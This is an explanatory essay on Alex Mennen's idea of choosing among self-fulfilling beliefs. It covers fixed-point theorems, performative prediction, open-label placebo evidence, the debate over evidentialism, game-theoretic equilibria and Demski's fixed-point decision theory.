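# "When Wishful Thinking Works": choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

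## Beliefs that change what they are about

Most beliefs have no effect on the facts they concern. A few do, and sometimes several incompatible beliefs would each turn out to be correct if someone held it. In *When wishful thinking works*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, Alex Mennen (2018) argued that in such a case an agent (a person or machine that forms beliefs and acts on them) may as well hold whichever of these beliefs has the best consequences.

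Mennen credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of advanced AI. Abram Demski later took up the idea. His story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019) links to Mennen's post, and in November 2023 he set out FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, a general account of choice based on much the same rule. LessWrong's *self fulfilling refuting prophecies* page lists both pieces under his name.

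Wishful thinking in the ordinary sense means believing something because it would be pleasant if it were true. A man who feels sure that his lottery ticket will win may enjoy the week before the draw, but his confidence doesn't affect which numbers come up, and on the evidence he is wrong. In Mennen's cases, the belief helps cause the outcome. LessWrong's short entry on self-fulfilling prophecies gives the example of believing "I'm confident", which can raise a person's confidence and so make the belief true. The opposite belief can make itself true by lowering her confidence. Someone who adopts either belief makes no mistake about the facts, though she would probably be worse off with the second. Wishful thinking is therefore permitted only as a way of choosing among accurate beliefs, a choice the man with the lottery ticket doesn't have.

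### The response function

Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to a proposition, and let f(p) be the probability that the proposition would actually have if the agent assigned it probability p. The function f is the response function, and a fixed point of f is a value of p for which f(p) = p.

Fixed points matter because of calibration. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the usual requirement that, among the events to which an agent assigns probability p, a proportion of about p should occur. If events the agent rates at 30% happen 80% of the time, the agent is badly calibrated. For a single event, the stated probability should match the event's actual chance. If that chance depends on the agent's belief, the two match exactly when p is a fixed point.

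Three simple response functions show how much the situation can vary.

Suppose first that f(p) = 0.3 for every p. The proposition might be that it will rain tomorrow. The chance of rain is 30% whatever the agent believes, so the only accurate belief is p = 0.3. Probability textbooks usually assume this case.

Mennen's post gives the example f(p) = 1 − p. An agent who is certain of the proposition makes it certainly false, and one who gives it a probability of 0.8 makes its real chance 0.2. The belief is accurate only when p = 1 − p, which means p = 0.5. So although the belief strongly influences the fact, an agent who wants to be accurate has only one option.

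When f(p) = p, the proposition's chance of being true matches whatever probability the agent assigns it, so every belief from 0 to 1 is accurate. Evidence therefore cannot determine which belief she should hold, but her preferences can. If she values the proposition's being true at 10 and its being false at 0, her expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 10p, which is highest at p = 1. Under Mennen's rule, she should be certain that the proposition is true, and that belief will be accurate.

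Here, a belief is self-fulfilling if it would be accurate if held, and some other belief would also have been accurate if held instead. Only the third case contains such beliefs. Everyday usage is looser, but without the second condition, a forecast that the sun will rise would count as self-fulfilling merely because it comes true.

### Bank runs, prices and polls

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. Merton (1948) introduced it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, and much of its assets is readily available as cash. One Wednesday a rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the long queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter the comet's orbit. He also mentions, but does not pursue, the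 reverse case of the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

Unlike Mennen's set-up, Merton's definition requires the prophecy to be false at the beginning and to become true through the behaviour it provokes. Michael Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the criterion that at least some of the people involved must fail to understand how their own belief helped to produce the result. The depositors, for example, suppose that the bank was failing all along. Mennen's agent, by contrast, knows the response function, sees that several beliefs would be accurate, and deliberately picks one. Merton, who was mainly concerned with racial discrimination, was writing about a social pathology, and some of his examples depend on people not seeing what they are doing.

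The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Formal replies came in 1954 from Herbert Simon, on election forecasts, and from Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, on prices. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps quiet, from public ones, which people can react to, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true after everyone had reacted to it.

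An invented election shows how a published forecast can be accurate even though it changes the result. Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that some voters sympathise with underdogs, so each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by 0.2 percentage points. If a pollster publishes his private forecast of 60%, she gets 58%. If he publishes 58% instead, she gets 58.4%. The forecast that matches the result is the solution of P = 60 − 0.2(P − 50), which is about 58.3%. The pollster can therefore publish an accurate forecast if he anticipates the voters' reaction, whereas Morgenstern's argument would suggest that he has to stay silent.

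Both 1954 papers relied on a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer for the general result. The theorem applies to any non-empty set of points in a finite-dimensional space that is closed (it includes its own boundary), bounded, and convex (the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it). Any continuous function that sends each point of such a set to a point in the same set must send at least one point to itself.

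Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a pencil drawing to show why a correct public prediction exists in one dimension. The drawing is a square with the prediction along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The response function is a curve drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. It starts on or above the diagonal, because an outcome cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because an outcome cannot be more than 1. The curve must therefore touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, there is a correct public prediction.

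If any one of the conditions is dropped, a fixed point may not exist. Adding 1 moves every point of an unbounded line. A quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which has a hole and so is not convex. Halving moves every number strictly between 0 and 1, because its only fixed point, 0, lies outside that set. Probabilities always meet the conditions on the set. With two propositions, for example, there are four combinations of true and false, and the ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among them form a solid tetrahedron. Only continuity can fail. Mennen's example is a proposition defined as "the agent gives this proposition a probability below 0.5". It is true if p is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so f drops from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, and no probability is accurate.

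Later work limits the theorem to a claim about what is possible in principle, though it does not refute the mathematics. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may therefore never find the correct prediction even though it exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics of the continuity assumption, including Richard Henshel, who hold that real social reactions are not continuous and that the 1954 result rarely applies.

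Brouwer's theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are. Palacio-Vera's model suggests when to expect more than one. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do (like drivers avoiding a traffic jam), from "trackers", who do the same (like depositors in a bank run). Hermits make the response function slope downwards, and a continuous downward curve can cross the diagonal only once. Trackers make it slope upwards, so it may cross several times. Palacio-Vera finds that in a group of trackers, a public prediction that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private prediction was available.

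### Agents inside the world they reason about

MIRI's researchers came to the same mathematics through the theory of machine reasoning. Standard models of a rational agent place it outside its environment, receiving observations through one channel and sending out actions through another, so its thoughts make no difference until it acts. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, so their thinking can affect that world. A program runs on a physical computer, and other agents may read its code, predict what it will conclude, and act on the prediction. A complete description of such a world includes the agent's own beliefs and other agents' predictions of them. An agent that tries to form accurate beliefs about everything in that world will eventually have to deal with a response function that is not constant.

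The simplest example of the difficulty is a sentence about the reasoner's own probabilities, such as "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," from the 2013 announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The sentence is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. The underlying paper, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) attributes to Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, lets the reasoner be very slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. The reasoner can then believe that its probability is arbitrarily close to 30%, with a 30% chance of being just below and a 70% chance of being just above. The sentence is true exactly when its probability is below 30%, so 30% is the right probability to assign it.

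The proof that such a consistent assignment exists uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose value at a point may be a whole set. In effect, a vertical line fills in any jump in the graph, so the graph has to cross the diagonal somewhere. Mennen makes the same repair for discontinuous response functions by adding a small random error that the agent does not know, and obtains beliefs that are almost fixed points. The 2013 proof does not give a way to compute the assignment.

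*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with programs that predict one another. In the game of Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no outcome is consistent, because the loser would always have switched. If each predicts by running the other's code, neither finishes. The paper therefore introduces a hypothetical oracle that programs can ask whether a given program's probability of returning 1 is above or below some threshold. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. If a program asks whether it will itself return 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite, the oracle has to answer yes half the time and no half the time. This corresponds to the solution p = 0.5 for f(p) = 1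 − p. The proof that such an oracle exists again uses a version of Kakutani's theorem.

In logical induction, the 2016 algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues, probabilities are prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. The aim is to set prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits over time. The traders' orders depend on the prices, but the prices also have to take account of the orders. To resolve this circularity, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires in its definition of a trading strategy that orders vary continuously with prices, which lets the algorithm look for a fixed point of the trades. One result is that the reasoner has accurate beliefs about its own current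 beliefs, without the usual paradoxes.

Logical decision theory, a related line of work, is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself would reason that the copy will decide whatever it decides. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a member of the family called functional decision theory, notes that its proponents have not explained how to compute the probabilities of outcomes on the assumption that the procedure gives an output it does not actually give. The proponents themselves list this as the main open question. The informal note *On decision-prediction fixed points* connects the theory to embedded agency by suggesting that, for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting its own action and deciding on it should be the same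 thing.

Mennen's post does not mention embedded agency or logical decision theory, but it cites the 2013 result and logical induction. The connection is a shared problem, beliefs that are part of their own subject matter, and the use of fixed-point theorems to solve it. Those theorems guarantee that at least one consistent set of beliefs exists, but they do not select one when there are several. For example, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), there is an oracle that would lead the players to it, even if the equilibrium is bad for everyone. Mennen proposes choosing among consistent sets of beliefs according to the agent's own preferences.

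## A placebo that works if you believe in it

Mennen gives the example of a patient whose ailment a placebo can cure. She knows the pill contains no drug, but it will work if she believes it will. Mennen concludes that the patient may as well believe it will work, since she will then be right and will get better.

The general argument uses Brouwer's theorem to show that a continuous response function has at least one fixed point. When there are several, accuracy gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another, so she may hold the one with the highest expected utility.

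Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let p be the probability that the patient gives to her own recovery, and suppose that her actual chance of recovering depends on p in this way:

- if p is 0.4 or less, the chance is 0.2;
- if p is 0.6 or more, the chance is 0.8;
- in between, the chance is 0.2 + 3(p − 0.4), which rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8.

A belief of 0.2 falls in the lowest range and produces a 0.2 chance of recovery, so it is accurate. A belief of 0.8 is also accurate. In the middle range, solving p = 0.2 + 3(p − 0.4) gives p = 0.5, which is a third fixed point. If recovery is worth 1 to the patient and continued illness is worth 0, the three beliefs have expected utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and under Mennen's rule she should hold 0.8.

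If a patient instead believes that her chance of recovery is 0.2, evidence could not show her that she is mistaken. About twenty of every hundred patients who think as she does will recover, as they expected. She is therefore well calibrated, although she is worse off than she needed to be.

Mennen does not defend optimism in general. Even in this example, the patient should not be certain of recovery, because a belief of 1 produces a chance of only 0.8. The argument also does not support an optimistic prior, a hopeful set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence. The patient needs to know the response function before she can choose among its fixed points, and its shape is a question of fact. If she assumes the function above out of hope, but her chance is 0.2 whatever she believes, her belief of 0.8 is wrong.

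### What open-label placebos do

An "open-label" placebo is one that people know is a placebo when they take it. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants and found a small average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person given a placebo did better than about 64% of the people in the control groups. The benefit was larger in patients (0.47) than in generally healthy volunteers (0.29).

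The benefit appeared mainly in self-reported outcomes, where the effect was 0.39. For objective outcomes, such as physiological measurements, it was 0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in these trials know whether they are getting a placebo, so hopeful reporting may account for part of the difference. *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results from a migraine trial. Three months of open-label placebos did not reduce the number of headache days, but patients had less pain-related disability and a better quality of life.

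It is less clear that belief produces the benefit. In most trials the experimenters tell participants that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically and that it is important to keep taking the pills. They usually add that a positive attitude is not necessary, whereas in Mennen's example the benefit depends on belief. Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 with an encouraging explanation of this kind and 0.11 without one, but only eight comparisons lacked the explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

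Schaefer, Liedtke and Enge (2025), in *Roles of administration route, expectation, and belief in placebos*, asked 122 healthy volunteers to look at distressing pictures before and after using a saltwater nasal spray. Distress fell further among those who knew the spray was a placebo and had read about placebo effects than among those who thought it had a technical purpose. People's belief that open-label placebos can work weakly predicted how much their distress fell, but their expectation that the spray would help them did not. Neither result is conclusive, because the researchers asked about expectations before the volunteers had read anything about placebos, and about belief only at the end, when any relief could already have influenced the answers.

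Timing may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *The role of expectations and tailored feedback on the open-label Placebo effect* (2026), a ten-day online study, expectations helped explain individual results only after participants had some experience of the treatment.

The most favourable evidence for Mennen's example comes from a trial of 130 adults with chronic low back pain by Elisabeth Winkler, Regine Klinger and colleagues. The exercise company Feldy described it in October 2026 in *Open label placebo for chronic low back pain*. People who expected more relief got more, at both three weeks and three months. That could be because people with milder problems are more hopeful, but the researchers also varied expectations directly, by showing an encouraging video to half the participants on each treatment. The placebo with this video clearly beat no treatment, and so did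 a real painkiller with a neutral video. Each group had only about two dozen people.

Even if expectation explains the whole placebo effect, Mennen's example needs that effect to be strong. For two beliefs both to be accurate, the chance of recovery must differ between them by exactly as much as the beliefs do. A patient who moves from 0.2 to 0.8 needs belief alone to raise her chance of recovery by 60 percentage points. If belief has only a weak influence, the response function rises too slowly to meet the diagonal more than once, so she has only one accurate belief and nothing to choose. The trials cannot settle whether belief has a strong enough effect, because they compare people who received a placebo with people who did not, and do not measure how recovery varies with confidence. But effects of the size that Fendel and colleagues report make widely separated accurate beliefs look unlikely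 for most ailments, so the placebo serves the argument better as a thought experiment.

### Why only accurate beliefs?

An obvious objection is that if beliefs have consequences, the agent should pick the belief with the best consequences, accurate or not. In the example above, this would not help the patient, since no belief gives her a better chance than 0.8. But suppose her chance of recovery is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate belief is 0.5, which gives her an even chance. If she were certain of recovery, her chance would be 0.9, so requiring accuracy seems to lower her chance by 40 percentage points.

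Mennen replies that an agent cannot choose an inaccurate belief on these grounds. If the patient picks certainty because it would give her a 0.9 chance, she already thinks her chance is 0.9. So her real belief is 0.9, which produces a chance of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Once she takes that into account, her belief becomes 0.82, which produces a chance of 0.756, and the next step gives 0.7048. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, the only belief that equals the chance it produces.

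The reply works only if the world reacts to the same belief that the agent reasons with. Suppose instead that the patient's body responds to a gut feeling of confidence, while she plans with a separate, considered estimate. If she can raise the gut feeling to 1, perhaps by watching encouraging videos, her chance of recovery becomes 0.9. Her considered estimate can then accurately be 0.9, and no regress begins, because revising that estimate doesn't affect her body. Similarly, when a doctor persuades a patient that she is certain to recover, the doctor correctly believes 0.9 and only the patient is overconfident.

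In Mennen's model, a single set of probabilities both guides the agent's reasoning and affects the world, so the reply succeeds within the model. People may not work that way. Schaefer and colleagues suspect that open-label placebos work mainly through unconscious processes, because the change in their volunteers' distress had little to do with what the volunteers consciously expected or how much they later thought the spray had helped. If that is right, a patient could have good practical reasons to cultivate a feeling she does not endorse as an estimate.

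### "You get to pick"

Mennen tells an agent facing several fixed points, "You get to pick." Philosophers disagree about what sort of choice this is. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for or against a belief, but in the placebo case the evidence seems to leave the patient with three equally good options.

The philosopher Andrew Reisner devised a purer case, which Selim Berker sets out in a Harvard course handout, *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017). A computer reads Alice's beliefs and then displays a number, following rules she knows. If she believes that one particular number n will appear, the computer displays n/2 + 1 when n is zero or more, and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. If she has no such belief, or more than one, it displays 16. If she expects 16, the screen shows 9, and if she expects 9, it shows 5.5. Her prediction of a particular number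 comes true only if that number is 2 or −2.

Reisner argues that Alice has no evidence about which number will appear, because she has no evidence about what she will believe. Yet it seems permissible for her to believe that it will be 2, or that it will be −2, and impermissible to believe that it will be any other number. If so, some reasons for belief do not come from evidence, and evidentialism is false.

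Berker raises several difficulties. Alice could believe only that an even number will appear. Since this doesn't predict a particular number, the computer displays 16 and she is right. It is also unclear whether she must find a stable belief. Perhaps she should suspend judgement at first, then believe 16 when she notices that she has suspended judgement, then believe 9, and so on, always following her latest evidence. And once she believes 2, she has excellent evidence for it, namely that she believes it and that the computer will respond accordingly. She also loses her reason to believe −2. This last point confines the evidentialist's problem to the moment before Alice has made up her mind, but that is when Mennen's rule applies.

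A related dispute concerns uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a proposition rational. Permissivists reject this and say that evidence can allow more than one. Berker lists Jonathan Drake, Matthew Kopec and Thomas Raleigh as philosophers who have used self-fulfilling cases to argue for permissivism. Anantharaman (2021), in *Permissivism and self‐fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness by arguing that such cases fall outside epistemic rationality, the kind of rationality concerned with truth and evidence. On this view, epistemic rationality means tracking truths that do not depend on one's own mind, and a self-fulfilling belief does not track such a truth.

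Anantharaman's argument may exclude too much. When f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the patient's chance of recovery depends on her mind, as it does in the first example, but a patient who believes 0.7 still seems to have made an ordinary mistake about her prospects. Permissivism can explain this more easily, since it can require accuracy in both cases and say that three beliefs meet that requirement in the first example. Mennen's advice is compatible with either view, because the permissivist can let preferences decide among the beliefs that the evidence allows, and Anantharaman can treat the whole choice as practical.

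### When the response function jumps

So far the response function has been continuous. Suppose instead that it jumps, because a patient who becomes too confident stops doing her exercises. If her belief is below 0.6, her chance of recovery is 0.8, so her belief is too low. If it is 0.6 or more, her chance is 0.2, so her belief is too high. No belief she could have is accurate.

Mennen deals with such cases using Kakutani's theorem, the extension of Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets. On the same kind of space, it guarantees that some point belongs to its own set, provided that every set is non-empty and convex and that the graph is closed, so that it includes any point it approaches. A response function with jumps can be made to meet these conditions in two steps:

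1. Add the missing boundary points to the graph. At p = 0.6 the function now has two values, 0.8 (which it approaches from below) and 0.2.
2. At each p, fill in everything between the values. At p = 0.6 this gives the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

That interval contains 0.6, so 0.6 is a fixed point of the enlarged function. But a patient who believes exactly 0.6 still has a 0.2 chance of recovery, so her belief isn't yet accurate. Mennen's small random error closes this gap. If the error puts her just below 0.6 two-thirds of the time and just above it one-third of the time, her overall chance of recovery is (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6, and her belief is accurate to within the size of the error. If there are several such approximate fixed points, she can rank them by expected utility as before.

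The patient must not know whether the error put her belief just above or just below 0.6. If she knew it was just below, she would know that her chance was 0.8 and would want to revise her belief.

### From beliefs to actions

Mennen next applies the rule to actions. The usual advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Alternatively, the agent can act however she believes she will act. If she believes there is a 70% chance she will take the pill, she takes it with probability 0.7.

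For an agent like this, the response function is f(p) = p, so every probability is a fixed point. Suppose that taking the pill is worth 0.8 to her and leaving it is worth 0.2. If she takes it with probability q, her expected utility is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1. The best fixed point is therefore the belief that she will certainly take the pill, and if she adopts that belief, she takes it. In this simple case, choosing the best accurate belief is equivalent to choosing the best action.

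The two can differ when other people respond to what the agent expects to do. In ordinary decision theory, she never needs to randomise, because no mixture of actions beats the best single action. But if her strategy is common knowledge, a change in her beliefs about her own action changes other players' beliefs and therefore what they do. Mennen suggests this helps make sense of games in which players do best to randomise.

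The stag hunt is a useful test because it has a good equilibrium and a bad one. Two hunters, A and B, each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone. The version below appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on cooperation between AI systems. A's payoff is listed first in each pair.

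| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A hunts hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A hunts stag with probability q, B expects 3q from stag and 1 + q from hare, so B prefers stag when q is above one half. The game has three Nash equilibria. Both hunters can hunt stag and get 3 each, both can hunt hare and get 1 each, or each can choose between them at random with equal probability and get 1.5 on average.

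Suppose B knows A's strategy and always makes the best response to it, while A knows this and chooses among fixed points. A can see that if she expects to hunt stag, B will hunt stag too, so she picks that belief and both get 3. Mennen claims that, in general, the player who chooses among fixed points will get whichever Nash equilibrium she likes best.

This claim needs the extra condition that A's action at each fixed point is a best response to B's. The stag hunt happens to satisfy this condition, but without it A is not confined to Nash equilibria. Suppose A chooses Top or Bottom and B chooses Left or Right. Top gives A 2 if B goes Left and 4 if B goes Right, while Bottom gives her 1 and 3. B prefers Left if A plays Top and Right if A plays Bottom. Top is better for A whatever B does, so the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, where A gets 2. But if A acts as she expects to act, she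 can expect to play Bottom. B then goes Right and A gets 3. That outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since A would gain by switching to Top once B had committed to Right.

Mennen says it is unclear exactly what will happen when both players choose fixed points. Suppose both hunters expect to hunt hare, and A considers expecting to hunt stag instead. Her payoff drops from 1 to 0 if B's expectation stays the same, but rises to 3 if B reasons the same way and switches too. Whether A gains by switching depends on what she should suppose about B when she considers it, and Mennen does not settle this. He does expect the players to reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. This rules out the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, since both would do better hunting stag.

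### Choosing an equilibrium together

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, pointed out that the outcome may also depend on whether the players share a source of randomness, such as a coin that both can see. The stag hunt doesn't need one, because both players prefer the same outcome. But suppose two friends want to spend the evening together. One values the cinema at 2 and the theatre at 1, and the other has the reverse preferences. An evening apart is worth nothing to either. If each tosses a private coin to decide where to go, they meet only half the time and average 0.75 each. If they both follow one public coin, they always meet and average 1.5 each.

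Even players with identical interests can fail to coordinate without shared randomness. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes a game in which two players score only if they choose the same option. Matching on X is worth 1, and matching on Y is worth u, which each player observes with a small independent error. If both players choose Y whenever u looks greater than 1, they may choose differently when u is very close to 1, because one may see a number just above 1 and the other a number just below it. The post proves that any policies with independent randomness do poorly for some value of u. The errors make each player's probability of choosing Y change continuously with u, so if the players mostly choose X when u is low and Y when it is high, they match only half the time at some value in between. A shared random number solves this problem by giving both players the same random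 threshold, which is unlikely to fall between their two observations. This protects them against the worst value of u. Players who agree on probabilities for u and care only about their average score do not need it.

Agents can also have trouble getting from a bad equilibrium to a good one. *Reflective oracles and superationality* considers agents that adjust their strategies only when a small change would help both of them. In its version of the stag hunt, where hare is worth 3, two such agents can get stuck hunting hare. Small joint increases in their probabilities of hunting stag hurt them both until each probability reaches 3/8, and help them after that. Mennen's agent avoids this trap because she compares whole fixed points instead of moving between them by small improvements.

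In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) had already tried to build the choice of a good equilibrium into reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices from the previous section that let programs predict one another. Many oracles can be consistent with the same set of programs, so Garrabrant proposed selecting one that is Pareto-optimal for the programs' goals. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. The cooperative oracle would select 1, so both would cooperate.

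Ordinary Pareto optimality cannot narrow down the consistent oracles when the oracle serves every possible program. For each program with some goal there is another with the opposite goal, so any change that is better for one is worse for the other, and every consistent oracle counts as optimal. Garrabrant instead considers only the goals of programs that a computation depends on. If a third program's goal is for the two players to defect, that goal doesn't count, because neither player consults the oracle about that program. Deciding when one computation depends on another is difficult, and Garrabrant described his definition, based on what a program's code asks the oracle, as clunky. He later stopped the series of posts so that a co-author could write up the work more formally.

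## A robot whose motor follows its own prediction

Mennen's patient has to know the response function before she can choose among its fixed points. In *FixDT*, Demski (2023) considers an agent that has only hypotheses about the response function and must use them to choose a belief. He doesn't present the theory as very new. Garrabrant named it, and Demski credits the ideas, in rough order of priority, to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself, Daniel Hermann, TJ, Sahil and Martin Soto.

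His opening example is magic that works only for people who believe in it. An agent that starts from a prior, as in standard Bayesian theory, has nothing to choose, because its prior already determines whether it expects the magic to work. A FixDT agent starts instead from a function that takes any set of probabilities the agent might hold and gives the probabilities the agent thinks would then be true. An ordinary prior is the special case in which the function gives the same probabilities whatever the agent believes.

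The agent must then settle on one set of probabilities. The epistemic constraint requires these to be a fixed point of the agent's function, and the instrumental constraint requires the one with the highest expected utility. This is Mennen's rule, except that the agent applies it to its own estimate of the response function. If the estimate is wrong, the agent can satisfy both constraints and still hold an inaccurate belief. Demski also requires the function to be continuous, so that a fixed point exists, and he defends this requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know its own beliefs.

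### Combining hypotheses

An agent with several hypotheses gives each a weight and takes the weighted average of their outputs. When the hypotheses are ordinary forecasts, equal weights on 20% and 60% give 40%. But a FixDT hypothesis can also express a single constraint and leave everything else unchanged.

Demski gives the example of two events, A and B. One hypothesis is only that A has a probability of 1/5. Given any set of probabilities, it rescales them so that A gets 1/5 and changes them as little as possible otherwise. The other hypothesis is only that A and B always occur together, so it rules out the cases where just one occurs and scales up the rest. Suppose the agent gives the hypotheses equal weight and tries out a probability of 0.25 for each of the four cases.

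| | Both occur | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities tried | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output of "A has probability 1/5" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Output of "A and B occur together" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The average differs from the probabilities the agent tried, so those probabilities are not a fixed point. If the agent instead assigns 0.2 to both events occurring, 0.8 to neither occurring and 0 to the other two cases, both hypotheses leave these probabilities unchanged, and so does their average. This is the only fixed point, provided that the agent gives some probability to both events occurring and some to neither occurring. It fully satisfies both constraints, so changing the weights doesn't move it, as weights matter only when hypotheses conflict.

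### Actions as predictions

If FixDT chose only a robot's probabilities, the robot would need another decision rule to turn them into movements. Demski avoids this by connecting the motor directly to the robot's probability that the motor will run. Suppose the motor runs whenever this probability is above 3/4 and stays off otherwise. The robot would then be right if it were certain that the motor will run, and also if it were certain that the motor won't. If the robot prefers the motor to run, it picks the first belief and the motor starts.

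The robot no longer needs a list of available actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities. Demski compares his typing to a general's deployment of troops. His fingers respond to what he expects them to type, and the troops respond to where the general expects them to go. He similarly treats observation as a hypothesis that adjusts the agent's probabilities by checking the world instead of guessing.

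*Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, a post from June 2026, applies this idea to people. A candidate who sincerely expects to win an election may attract helpers because of her confidence, so her expectation can affect the result, as an action would. The post also suggests an explanation for procrastination. In this model, a person takes the action she knows is best only if she also expects to take it, and her habits and self-image influence that expectation.

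### Agents who believe they are linked

FixDT also offers a way for agents to cooperate. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose, as in Garrabrant's example for cooperative oracles, one player thinks the other's probability of cooperating will equal her own, p. Her expected payoff is then 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p. The best fixed point is p = 1, so she cooperates, and the other player does too if he reasons the same way.

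Demski compares this to a "Löbian handshake", in which programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will. In a footnote he concedes that his version is little better than evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An evidential agent also cooperates if she believes that her choice and the other player's are correlated. Demski knew of no account of how agents following either theory could learn to cooperate on this basis.

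Logical decision theory also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but a FixDT agent relies on a hypothesis about the link, and if that hypothesis is false, the other player can exploit her cooperation. By comparing fixed points, FixDT avoids logical decision theory's open question about outputs that a procedure does not actually give. But the response function raises a similar question, because it must specify what would happen if the agent held beliefs that she does not hold. Demski calls the idea of a true response function "metaphysically questionable". Many logical decision theorists also want agents to choose their policies as if they had not yet seen their evidence, and Demski leaves combining this with FixDT to future work.

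### Can the robot learn what it controls?

Demski's main worry is how the robot learns which parts of the world follow its predictions. If engineers have to tell it, they are in effect giving it a list of actions again, so the robot should be able to find this out for itself. But it can't measure the response function directly, because on each occasion it sees only whether the motor runs, not how likely the motor was to run.

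To see the difficulty, suppose the motor follows the response function from the placebo example, with fixed points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot wants the motor to run. The robot gives a weight of 0.4 to this true response function and 0.6 to a false hypothesis, under which the motor's chance of running is always halfway between the robot's prediction and 0.2.

If the robot predicts 0.8, the true hypothesis gives the motor a 0.8 chance of running and the false one gives 0.5. Their weighted average is 0.62, so the robot concludes that a prediction of 0.8 would be inaccurate. The average matches the prediction only at 0.2, where both hypotheses correctly give the motor a 20% chance of running. The robot can therefore watch the motor for years without learning which hypothesis is true, and it never finds out that a prediction of 0.8 would also have been accurate.

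The outcome changes if the true hypothesis starts with a higher weight. With a weight of 0.7, the best fixed point of the average is about 0.69. The robot adopts that prediction, and the motor runs 80% of the time. This matches the rate under the true hypothesis, while the rate under the false one is about 45%. The robot therefore shifts weight towards the true hypothesis, and its prediction rises towards 0.8.

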